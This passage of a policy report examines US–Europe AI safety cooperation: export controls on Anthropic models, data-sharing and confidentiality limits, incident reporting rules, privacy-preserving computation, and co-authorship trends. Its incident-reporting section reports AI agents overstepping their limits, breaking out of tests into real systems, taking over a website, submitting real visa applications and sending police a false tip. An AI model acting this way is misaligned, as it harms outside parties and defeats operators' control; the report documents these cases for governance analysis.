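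An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release and ruled out compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Anthropic order turned this arrangement into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 supports that view. Without an export order, the company initially limited the model to a small group of partners, reportedly because the government asked it to.

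For Europeans, an informal veto may be worse than a licence requirement. A company refused an export licence can appeal within the Commerce Department, but a European agency that officials quietly leave off a list may never learn why, or whether the company or the government made the decision. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for its weak AI industry.

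### The "kill switch" debate

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, five days after the order. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that the United States and the EU had to be "strong partners in AI". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, she argued that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best models safely, because the two use each other's technology and have connected financial systems. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models.

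Many Europeans drew the harsher conclusion that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they depended on. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks they misread the order and that officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool they had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of its most valuable companies to stop serving customers.

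Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the order hurt American users too. But a hospital that relies on a model loses it whether the government wanted to punish Europe or was worried about a jailbreak. The fear is reasonable if officials can cut off access overnight, and they have not promised not to. In late June Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. He mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he returned without one.

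*Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a University of Surrey white paper by two of its researchers, compares the order with an earlier dispute over satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS was enough to persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. The researchers advise Britain to run powerful models on computers in the country, record the possible loss of access in the national risk register, and seek guarantees from governments instead of relying on company contracts. They don't recommend building a British rival to the leading American models, which they consider all but impossible given the cost.

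### Security gains and the cost of dependence

The security case for controls is stronger than the dispute over Amazon's report suggests. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, drawing on The Economist, reports that Mythos 5 broke into National Security Agency systems in controlled tests. A government has good reason to restrict such a model, and a reason to extend the restriction to allies, because a Russian agent could open an account in Frankfurt and companies can't easily tell who is behind one. Calcara and Meyers similarly argue that chip controls tend to spread to allies because smugglers go through whichever country has been left out.

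That argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was already on sale. It is also weaker if similar models remain available. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that other models with comparable hacking abilities faced no export controls. It also cites an open letter in which security experts complained that defenders had lost the best models for finding and fixing flaws. Chatham House adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

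Critics also argue that such controls drive customers away. Four days after the order, an industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would be less willing to commit to American AI. The critic Gary Marcus predicted in Fortune (2026) that many Chinese-born researchers would leave American labs. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* predicts that Chinese developers will benefit, since their best models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and American controls can't restrict them.

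These are predictions, and several date from the first days of the shutdown. The effects shown so far are narrower. The public lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic's security partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two. The shutdown interrupted the work of Legion's Canadian developers, and ENISA lost access it had just been offered. European governments began asking for guarantees and discussing how to manage without American models. But the EU also joined Pax Silica within weeks of the order, after receiving informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip controls. This suggests the EU had not decided to break with American technology. The security benefit is also unproven, since Anthropic said it knew of no disclosed jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm.

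If Europe turns to other suppliers, its businesses will benefit more than its testing institutes. A bank that loses access to Fable 5 can switch to a model from France's Mistral, or run a Chinese one on its own computers, and still get much of its work done. UK AISI and the AI Office can study general questions on such models, but they can't find out what Fable 5 can do by testing a different model. For that they need the guarantee Viola asked for, and it would have to cover unreleased models.

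## Limits on sharing data and test results

Testers with access to a model can't always tell colleagues abroad what they found. Suppose UK AISI discovers that an unreleased American model can write working attacks on a popular make of router. CAISI would want the test questions and a full record of what the model did, to repeat the test. The AI Office would want to know whether Europeans use the router. But UK AISI's contract with the developer may forbid it from sharing anything with either.

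Safety work needs to share five main kinds of material.

| Material | Who holds it | What restricts it | What is lost if it stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | Government institutes and independent testers | Fear that developers will train on them | Partners can't repeat the test |
| Full test transcripts | Testers and developers | Non-disclosure terms and fear of spreading attack methods | Partners see a score but not how the model got it |
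| User logs | Developers | Data protection law and companies' privacy promises | Evidence of how people misuse models in practice |
| Incident reports | Developers and the agencies they notify | Fear of lawsuits and fines, and confidentiality duties | Warnings that could prevent a repeat |
| Findings about dangerous abilities | Developers, institutes and security agencies | Classification and fear of helping attackers | Partners don't know which safeguards to strengthen |

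Test questions have to stay secret because a new model trained on the questions and answers may score well by recalling them. An institute that lends its questions relies on the borrower to have good computer security and not to show them to a developer. France took that risk when it lent an internal benchmark to the Network, although institutes could run the model under test on their own machines. When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question testers send.

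Transcripts matter because scores can mislead, as the institutes found when they compared the model's answers in the Network's first exercise. Transcripts of an unreleased model are more sensitive because they may contain written reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model.

### Personal data and the Data Privacy Framework

EU data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and chat logs contain a lot of it. Users paste in medical letters, job applications and complaints about named colleagues. Deleting the names often isn't enough, because a job, a town and an illness may together identify someone. A researcher in Paris who wants to send such logs to California needs a legal basis for using them and another for sending them out of the EU.

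A European Commission decision of 10 July 2023 lets companies in the EU send personal data to American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and publicly promised to follow its privacy rules. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break the promise. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies could obtain the data and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge that access. The Biden administration therefore created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints.

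Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, as Wery (2025) explains in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. The General Court found that the review court's judges had enough protection from dismissal and that judicial review after collection was sufficient. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month.

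The General Court assessed American law as it stood in 2023, and some of the safeguards have weakened since. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the board that oversees surveillance programmes, which left it without a quorum. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC need not be independent of the president. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that this has major implications for the framework. Duball reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the American and EU officials who run the framework disagree. These officials have an interest in defending their own agreement, but it was still in force when they spoke in November 2026.

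Both changes came out of a domestic argument about how far a president may control independent agencies, and neither was aimed at Europe. They still give Europeans reason to doubt American privacy promises, especially those that depend on an executive order a president can revoke.

The end of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework would do limited harm to joint testing, because most tests of dangerous abilities use hacking puzzles or biology questions and involve no personal data. Research on how real people use models would suffer most. CAISI and most non-profit testers can't join the framework, which is open only to organisations that the FTC or the Department of Transportation can regulate, so they have to rely on other arrangements, usually standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. Companies would fall back on the same terms, but their lawyers would then have to assess American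 surveillance law themselves. Britain has its own extension to the framework, but American companies can use it only if they belong to the EU version, so a ruling against the EU version could disrupt British research too.

### Confidentiality, classification and contracts

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need. The Commission can pass confidential information to a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It has no publicly known arrangement of this kind with CAISI or UK AISI, so its AI Office probably couldn't send either of them a developer's test records without the developer's consent.

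The EU's duty to keep developers' information confidential dates from 2024, before the worst of the political quarrels. Developers also have less reason to withhold information if they expect the EU to protect it.

American classification rules are decades old and apply most strictly to nuclear weapons, where information can be secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. If CAISI uses classified knowledge to judge a model's answers about a pathogen, it may be able to tell a foreign partner that the model failed a safety test but not which answer was dangerous. Britain has an advantage through Five Eyes and a 1958 agreement on nuclear cooperation. The EU has had an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007, but it doesn't oblige either side to share any.

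Classification may affect more AI work than it used to, because American security agencies are more involved in it. The National Security Agency (NSA) now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which co-wrote the October 2026 federal advice on AI incidents. If more testing takes place inside such agencies, Europeans may see fewer of the results, even if nobody in Washington has decided to exclude them.

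Developers' non-disclosure terms are also an older obstacle. Under the 2024 memorandum between the American and British institutes, the institutes' contracts with companies already took precedence. These terms can protect real secrets, but they can also prevent two institutes from discovering that they have found the same flaw. Governments could reduce the problem with little effort by asking each developer, before testing starts, for permission to share results with a named partner institute.

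### Incident reports

In 2026, AI agents began breaking out of tests and into real computer systems. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had compromised part of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude also attacked three organisations during testing.

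A good report on an AI agent's escape explains how the agent got out, what it did next and why nobody stopped it sooner. A tester in London could use those details to fix the same weakness. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report is equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to show what a company knew and when.

#### What Washington requires

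On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it.

The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), called notification "not optional" but named no penalty for companies that fail to report. It cited no law, only a memorandum that the leading developers had signed.

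The details of the reporting system are still to come. At the task force's first meeting, on 15 October, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael got the job of building it, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. According to a White House account, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

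On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA (the US federal cybersecurity agency) published voluntary advice titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if a hacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The advice also covers near misses, and "Notify Government" is one of its ten practices.

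#### What Brussels requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises the definition as covering death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property, and argues that the Hugging Face attack may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

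OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. It also filed a report about the takeover of the German website, a dormant wiki, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that this case hardly fits the definition of a serious incident. One reason to report a doubtful case is that, under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code sets deadlines for reports, but not for an event like the wiki takeover.

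A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, the "RubyGems" incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

The reporting rules on the two sides of the Atlantic differ in what they cover and how fast a company must act.

| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Deadline |
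|---|---|---|
| US federal government | "Incidents involving their models", which the task force did not define | Immediately |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours |
| EU | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Without undue delay |
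| Britain | Nothing specific to frontier AI | None |

Fischer and Presta report that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. The visa applications fit the American agencies' definition of a control incident, but if a model did the same to a French consulate, that might not count as a serious incident under the AI Act. Without a common definition, officials can't tell whether Europe has had fewer incidents than America or has only counted fewer.

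On 9 October, the day of the American statement, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The Commission asked for more in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

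*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The case is legally uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

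#### Whether reports cross the Atlantic

Neither the United States nor the European Union has announced a system for passing AI incident reports to the other. Companies share information with NIST, the NSA and CISA under the American advice, and report to the AI Office under the AI Act. Officials may well talk informally, but each side depends mainly on what companies choose to tell it or publish.

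Disclosure by companies can work well. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and allowed an outside investigation, so testers anywhere could learn from it. But companies are often slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then only emailed an address meant for general enquiries. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during another lab's tests, and did so only after a newspaper asked. Anthropic didn't detect until late September that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and the police learned of it in October. Since Americans and Australians had to wait as well, distrust of Europe doesn't explain the delays.

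Britain has no right to incident reports from AI developers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British AI safety policy, and notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. UK AISI may hear about a model breakout from a developer it works with, but the developer does not have to disclose it.

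No system for exchanging these reports existed before the political strain, which may make one harder to build. American officials could fear that the Commission would use a shared report to fine an American company, and the Commission would need a confidentiality arrangement before sending reports to the United States. The fear of fines is a regulatory conflict and would remain even if relations improved. It also applies to the United States, because the chair of the FTC, which can act against companies for deceptive practices, helps lead the American task force.

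A limited exchange would be much easier to agree on. Cybersecurity agencies on both sides already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a document. CISA could send ENISA a technical description of a breakout, leave out the company's name, and mark it for a small group of defenders. Civil aviation rules go further and require the country where a serious accident happened to notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, even if they are on bad terms.

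Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that AI incidents are often international and likely to recur. Uuk reports that she is pursuing the issue through the G7, G20 and United Nations. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Commons committee is asking for evidence on how the country could use that year to secure a global convention on AI safety.

### Computing together without handing over data

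Privacy-preserving methods let several parties compute results from their combined data while each keeps its own. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* recommends one of them, federated learning, for cooperation in sensitive fields such as medicine. Its example is Owkin, a French-American company whose software lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient records.

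Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects cancer in scans. A central server sends each of them the same starting model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' scans, which changes the numbers inside the model, and sends back only the changes. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients. If hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients raise one of the numbers by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the server raises it by the weighted average, 0.2. It sends the new model to all three, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving.

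The patient records never leave the hospitals, but the updates the hospitals send to the shared model can reveal information about those records. Researchers have reconstructed training images from such updates, and others have worked out whether a particular person's record was in the data. GMF warns that attackers can also identify people by combining datasets, and that standards of anonymity differ between countries. A dishonest participant can also corrupt the shared model by sending false updates.

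Federated learning suits only a small part of AI safety work, because it is a method for training models and most evaluations test existing ones. Developers could use it to build a shared filter for dangerous requests, with each company training on its own users' chats. To test a model in the same way, a developer would have to send it to every institute that held secret test questions, and few would do that with an unreleased model.

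Secure computation is better suited to shared statistics. Suppose three developers want to know how many users they have banned for seeking help with biological weapons, but none wants to reveal its own number. The true figures are 12, 30 and 7. Each developer splits its figure into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | True figure |
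|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | −35 | 7 | 12 |
| Developer B | 5 | 60 | −35 | 30 |
| Developer C | −20 | 11 | 16 | 7 |
| Total of the parts | 25 | 36 | −12 | 49 |

Each developer adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 49, the correct total, though no developer has seen another's figure. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that ensures a single part reveals nothing. But the method can't detect whether a developer entered a false figure. And if two of the three share their figures with each other, they can subtract both from the total to learn the third's.

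Differential privacy protects users by adding random noise to published statistics, so that nobody can tell whether one person's data was included. With a strict privacy setting, the noise might shift a count by about ten. That would hardly affect a count of 50,000 users who asked for help with computer code, but it would hide four who asked for help with a nerve agent. Safety researchers care most about rare cases like these.

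Secret test questions are better suited to a secure enclave, a sealed area inside a computer chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. The developer loads its encrypted model and the institute loads its encrypted questions. The chip issues a cryptographic certificate showing exactly which program is running, and both sides check it before they release their decryption keys. The program then runs the test, reports the score and erases everything else, so neither side gets the other's files.

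Enclaves have weaknesses too. Researchers have repeatedly broken into them, sometimes with cheap equipment attached to a computer's memory. The leading chips come from American companies, so a European institute that doubts American promises would still depend on American hardware. The certificate proves which program ran, but someone must also confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company sells. If the enclave releases only a score, testers cannot read the transcript, which might show that the model refused a task it could have done. Releasing the transcript, however, may renew the developer's worries about its secrets.

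These methods therefore work best for fixed tests with clear right answers, and can also help with statistics on common kinds of misuse. They are of little use for incident reports or detailed findings about a dangerous ability, because recipients have to read those.

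## Whether US and European safety researchers are growing apart

Researchers can do most AI safety research without unreleased models or secret test questions. A doctoral student in Amsterdam and a professor in Berkeley can download an open model, study when it deceives its users, and post their paper online without asking either government.

US and European researchers could still grow apart in two ways. They could work together less, which amounts to academic decoupling if joint papers, visits and shared funding fall for years by more than general trends explain. Or they could come to study different problems, so that even people on good terms would have little to work on together. Visa and grant rules mostly affect how much researchers work together, while funders' priorities mostly affect what they study.

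### New American limits on foreign colleagues

Three American science agencies, including CAISI's parent agency, NIST, tightened or tried to tighten their rules on foreign researchers in 2026. On 4 February, a NIST laboratory director confirmed to staff that researchers from abroad could stay no longer than three years, including time they had already spent there, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). NIST's two main campuses host more than 4,000 visiting associates alongside about 3,400 employees, and NIST researchers estimate that several hundred of them are not US citizens. The limit would hurt doctoral students most, because a doctorate often takes five years or more.

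NIST put nothing in writing, but staff heard that it would review people from China, Russia and four other "high-risk" countries starting in late March, people from "medium-risk" countries in the autumn, and people from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand by the end of the year. EU countries were in neither the first group nor the last, so they were presumably considered "medium-risk".

NIST partly retreated within five weeks. On 6 March, its acting director told researchers by email that there was no explicit ban and no "mandated time limit" (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). But NIST had not restored the contracts it had shortened, and some foreign researchers were leaving anyway.

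The cap would have changed little in CAISI's teams, since CAISI employs only US citizens and the reports concern physics and quantum laboratories. It could have affected the staff exchanges promised in the Technology Prosperity Deal, because a British tester at CAISI would presumably be a foreign guest of NIST. Few exchanges last three years, but a tester who has heard about the shortened contracts may decide not to come.

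The second agency was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In May 2026, Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* reported that some NIH units were privately telling grant holders to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the work took place in the United States. Officials also asked some researchers to remove published papers from their progress reports, according to Journal Metrics.

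NIH says it has changed nothing. According to NIH (2026), applicants have had to justify any "foreign component" since 2006. The dispute is about what counts as a foreign component. *Reminder*, a notice from Washington University in St. Louis, counts collaborations with people abroad that are likely to lead to joint papers, even if no money changes hands. Kristin West of COGR, an association of research universities, complained that NIH was treating a foreign co-author as evidence of a foreign component "without looking further". According to R&D World, this could catch a scientist who did all the work in America and then moved abroad.

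Some NIH-funded labs have also lost researchers to other countries. In a survey of about 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the news outlet STAT, cited by ITIF (2026), 13 percent said theirs had. The figure counts labs, so it doesn't show how many people left. Biomedical research overlaps little with AI safety, mainly in work on medical AI and on whether models can help someone make a pathogen.

The third agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), matters more because it funds much of the computer science research at American universities. On 8 July 2026 it announced that its grants would no longer pay for collaboration with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would also bar senior researchers on a grant from holding a post at a listed organisation or taking its money. NSF previously decided case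 by case, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

The US National Science Foundation's planned funding ban draws on twelve restricted party lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The lists consist largely of Chinese organisations. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes an estimate that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. But a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), says that Tsinghua University, a well-known institution, is not listed. Tsinghua publishes more AI safety papers than any other Chinese university or institute.

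The NSF rule was still a proposal on 4 December, when McKenzie (2026) described it in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* as a watered-down version of earlier plans. It would affect Europeans mainly through papers with authors in three or more countries. For example, if a California group with an NSF grant were writing a paper with colleagues in Helsinki, and those colleagues invited a partner from a listed Chinese university, the Californians would have to refuse the partner or leave the project.

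Such papers are common. In 2024, 20.7 percent of Finland's computer science papers with co-authors from two or more foreign countries had a Chinese co-author (Hladchenko, 2026, *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024*). However, the EU is also becoming more cautious. At the end of 2025, the European Commission announced that it would exclude Chinese universities from about half the calls in Horizon Europe, its main research programme. If both sides avoid the same Chinese partners, the NSF rule will disrupt fewer transatlantic projects.

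### Visas, jobs and conferences

Immigration rules affect AI safety more directly than NIST's cap or NIH's demands because they apply to every field. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled workers from abroad. Small non-profits that test models usually can't pay that, though a large AI company can for a researcher it badly wants.

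In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security finalised fixed terms of admission for foreign students and exchange visitors (Law360, *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*). Students could previously stay for as long as their studies lasted. A federal judge blocked the change in November, ruling that the department wanted to discourage something Congress had sought to encourage (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Administration Blocked from Ending ‘Duration of Status’ Immigration Policy*). Neither measure singles out Europeans.

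In May 2025 the EU launched "Choose Europe", a €500 million effort to attract researchers, and Britain followed with a £54 million fund. Germany and France have also simplified visas for researchers leaving the United States. However, *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) calls the United States the premier destination for top scientists even now.

Recruitment like this may not drive US and European researchers apart. A safety researcher who moves from Boston to Paris often keeps writing with former colleagues, and their new papers are transatlantic rather than purely American. The number of joint papers may therefore rise even though American laboratories lose researchers.

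NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, met in San Diego in December 2025, and researchers could also present their accepted papers at EurIPS, a partner event in Copenhagen. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. European venues save many people a flight and a visa application, but new collaborations often start when strangers talk after a presentation, which is less likely if they attend separate meetings.

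US researchers might also have found it harder to travel to Europe. An NSF draft would have stopped grants from paying for conference travel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research at Risk*. NSF has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals.

### What the publication data show

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted 11,829 AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, 6,772 with a Chinese author, 2,588 with a German author and 2,471 with a British one. American output grew by 66 percent over the period, while British and German output more than doubled. American papers averaged 48 citations each, compared with 38 for British papers and 32 for German ones.

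ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, reports that 30 percent of safety papers had an American author, and the later edition reports 21 percent. The two periods overlap by five years, so most of the difference must come from changes in the data or the counting. ETO also defines safety very broadly and uses a machine-learning model that sometimes makes mistakes to identify papers. Both figures are based on where authors work and don't measure whom they write with.

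*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) studied co-authorship in nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Raw counts can mislead because large countries appear on many papers. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52 with France, but these were only 5 percent of Italy's foreign collaborations and about 15 percent of Tunisia's. The study therefore compared the real links with those in random networks, where each country had about as many partners and joint papers as in reality, to find which real links were stronger.

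By this measure, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China between 2000 and 2021, while France, Italy and the Netherlands moved closer to both. The largest European producers moved further apart. So in 2021 the typical European AI researcher was in some ways better connected to the United States than to the rest of Europe.

Hladchenko's data cover nine EU countries and run to 2024. For each country, the table shows what share of its two-country computer science papers that year were written with each partner.

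| Country | With the US | With Britain | With China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Netherlands | 13.6% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Italy | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| France | 12.1% | 4.9% | 10.3% |
| Austria | 11.8% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Finland | 10.4% | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| Belgium | 9.4% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Spain | 9.3% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Sweden | 8.6% | 6.7% | 16.1% |

Americans also co-wrote 29 to 37 percent of these countries' computer science papers that involved researchers from two or more foreign countries. The American share of joint papers fell in most fields between 2010 and 2024. In medicine, for example, it dropped from 24.8 to 16.1 percent of two-country papers. China's share rose quickly, especially in engineering.

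A second study seems to contradict this. Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners*, measured the intensity of collaboration, which is the number of joint papers divided by the number that random pairing would produce. If the world published 10,000 papers, with Germany contributing to 1,000 and the United States to 2,000, random pairing would produce 200 joint papers. An actual count of 106 would give an intensity of 0.53.

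That was the average for fourteen western and southern EU countries with the United States in 2024, after a gradual rise since 2000. The average was 0.92 with Britain and 0.29 with China. The intensity can rise while the American share of Europe's joint papers falls, if the American share of all the world's papers falls faster. China's growth has had roughly that effect. The measure also gives low values to large countries, whose researchers find many partners at home.

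Collaboration intensity is a poor guide to political trust. In 2024, the same EU countries had a higher intensity with Russia, at 0.63, than with the United States. The figure for Russia was 0.81 in 2021, so a full-scale war and Russia's suspension from EU research programmes reduced it by about a fifth in three years.

American collaboration had fallen more sharply earlier. Clarivate's *Global research collaboration is changing*, which uses data to 2024, reports that American co-authorship with most countries dropped steeply between 2021 and 2022. Transatlantic relations were good then, under Joe Biden, so the pandemic is a more likely cause than political strain. It had kept people from meeting the partners they would have published with a year or two later.

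None of these datasets can show the effect of the recent strain, because they end in 2021 or 2024, before Vance's Paris speech in February 2025 and the peak of the Greenland dispute in January 2026. Even papers from 2025 would add little, since a paper published in mid-2025 usually reports work that researchers began in 2024 or earlier, with partners and grants they already had. Preprints shorten the delay, but the first full year of papers by people who chose their partners after the dispute peaked will probably be 2027.

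### How the United States and China drew apart

The documented decline in collaboration between American and Chinese researchers gives some idea of what to look for between the US and Europe. Between 2018 and 2022, the US government's China Initiative investigated researchers with Chinese ties. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Age of Disentangled Research?* finds that the number of joint papers stopped growing around 2018 and then fell. The fall was steep in materials science, while joint work in the arts and humanities was still increasing in 2023.

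The number of joint US-Chinese papers was 20 percent lower in 2024 than in 2017, according to a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. 胡 (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, cites the figure in a Chinese state newspaper to argue against the NSF rule. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but Clarivate also reports a fall in joint papers starting in 2019.

A 20 percent drop over seven years averages about 3 percent a year. At that pace, two years of transatlantic strain would reduce joint papers by roughly 6 percent. That would be hard to detect, because OpenAlex, the database behind Hladchenko's figures by field, has incomplete address records for about 30 percent of authors, and the share is higher for recent years.

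There are also good reasons to expect US-European collaboration to fall less than US-Chinese collaboration did. Washington has not investigated scientists for having European ties or put many European universities on its lists. Even after the decline, American and Chinese researchers remained each other's most frequent partners in AI. Europe's research ties with China had not clearly fallen by 2022, although political relations had become much worse.

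Fear can still reduce collaboration more than the rules require. The same article argues that European universities were avoiding Chinese partners even where no law required it. After NIH flags one of their papers, an American professor may similarly decide that a co-author in Copenhagen isn't worth the trouble.

### Whether they study different problems

A common view is that American safety researchers worry about catastrophes, such as models helping people build weapons or escaping human control, while Europeans worry about rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Official policy gives this view some support. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, while the EU's AI Act counts violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents.

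US and European AI safety policies overlap more than they appear to. The EU's code of practice names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Britain's AI Security Institute announced in 2025 that it would not work on bias.

Researchers divide into a safety camp and an ethics camp, but not obviously by continent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the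 camps.

The division is probably less complete than those numbers imply, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller trace it to different intellectual traditions. Safety researchers tend to see a badly specified goal where ethics researchers see a system that repeats existing injustice. Ethics researchers object that distant catastrophes distract from present harm, while safety researchers object that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on. These arguments take place within American universities as much as between America and Europe.

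The United States leads Europe in research on bias in AI, which is evidence against the view that rights-based work is mainly European. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds 389 papers from the United States, 79 from Britain and 60 from Germany. Because the United States leads most AI research, the ratios between countries are more informative than the totals. The United States produced 4.9 times as many papers on bias as Britain and, by ETO's broad count, 4.8 times as many on safety. Its lead over Germany is larger in bias research than in safety research.

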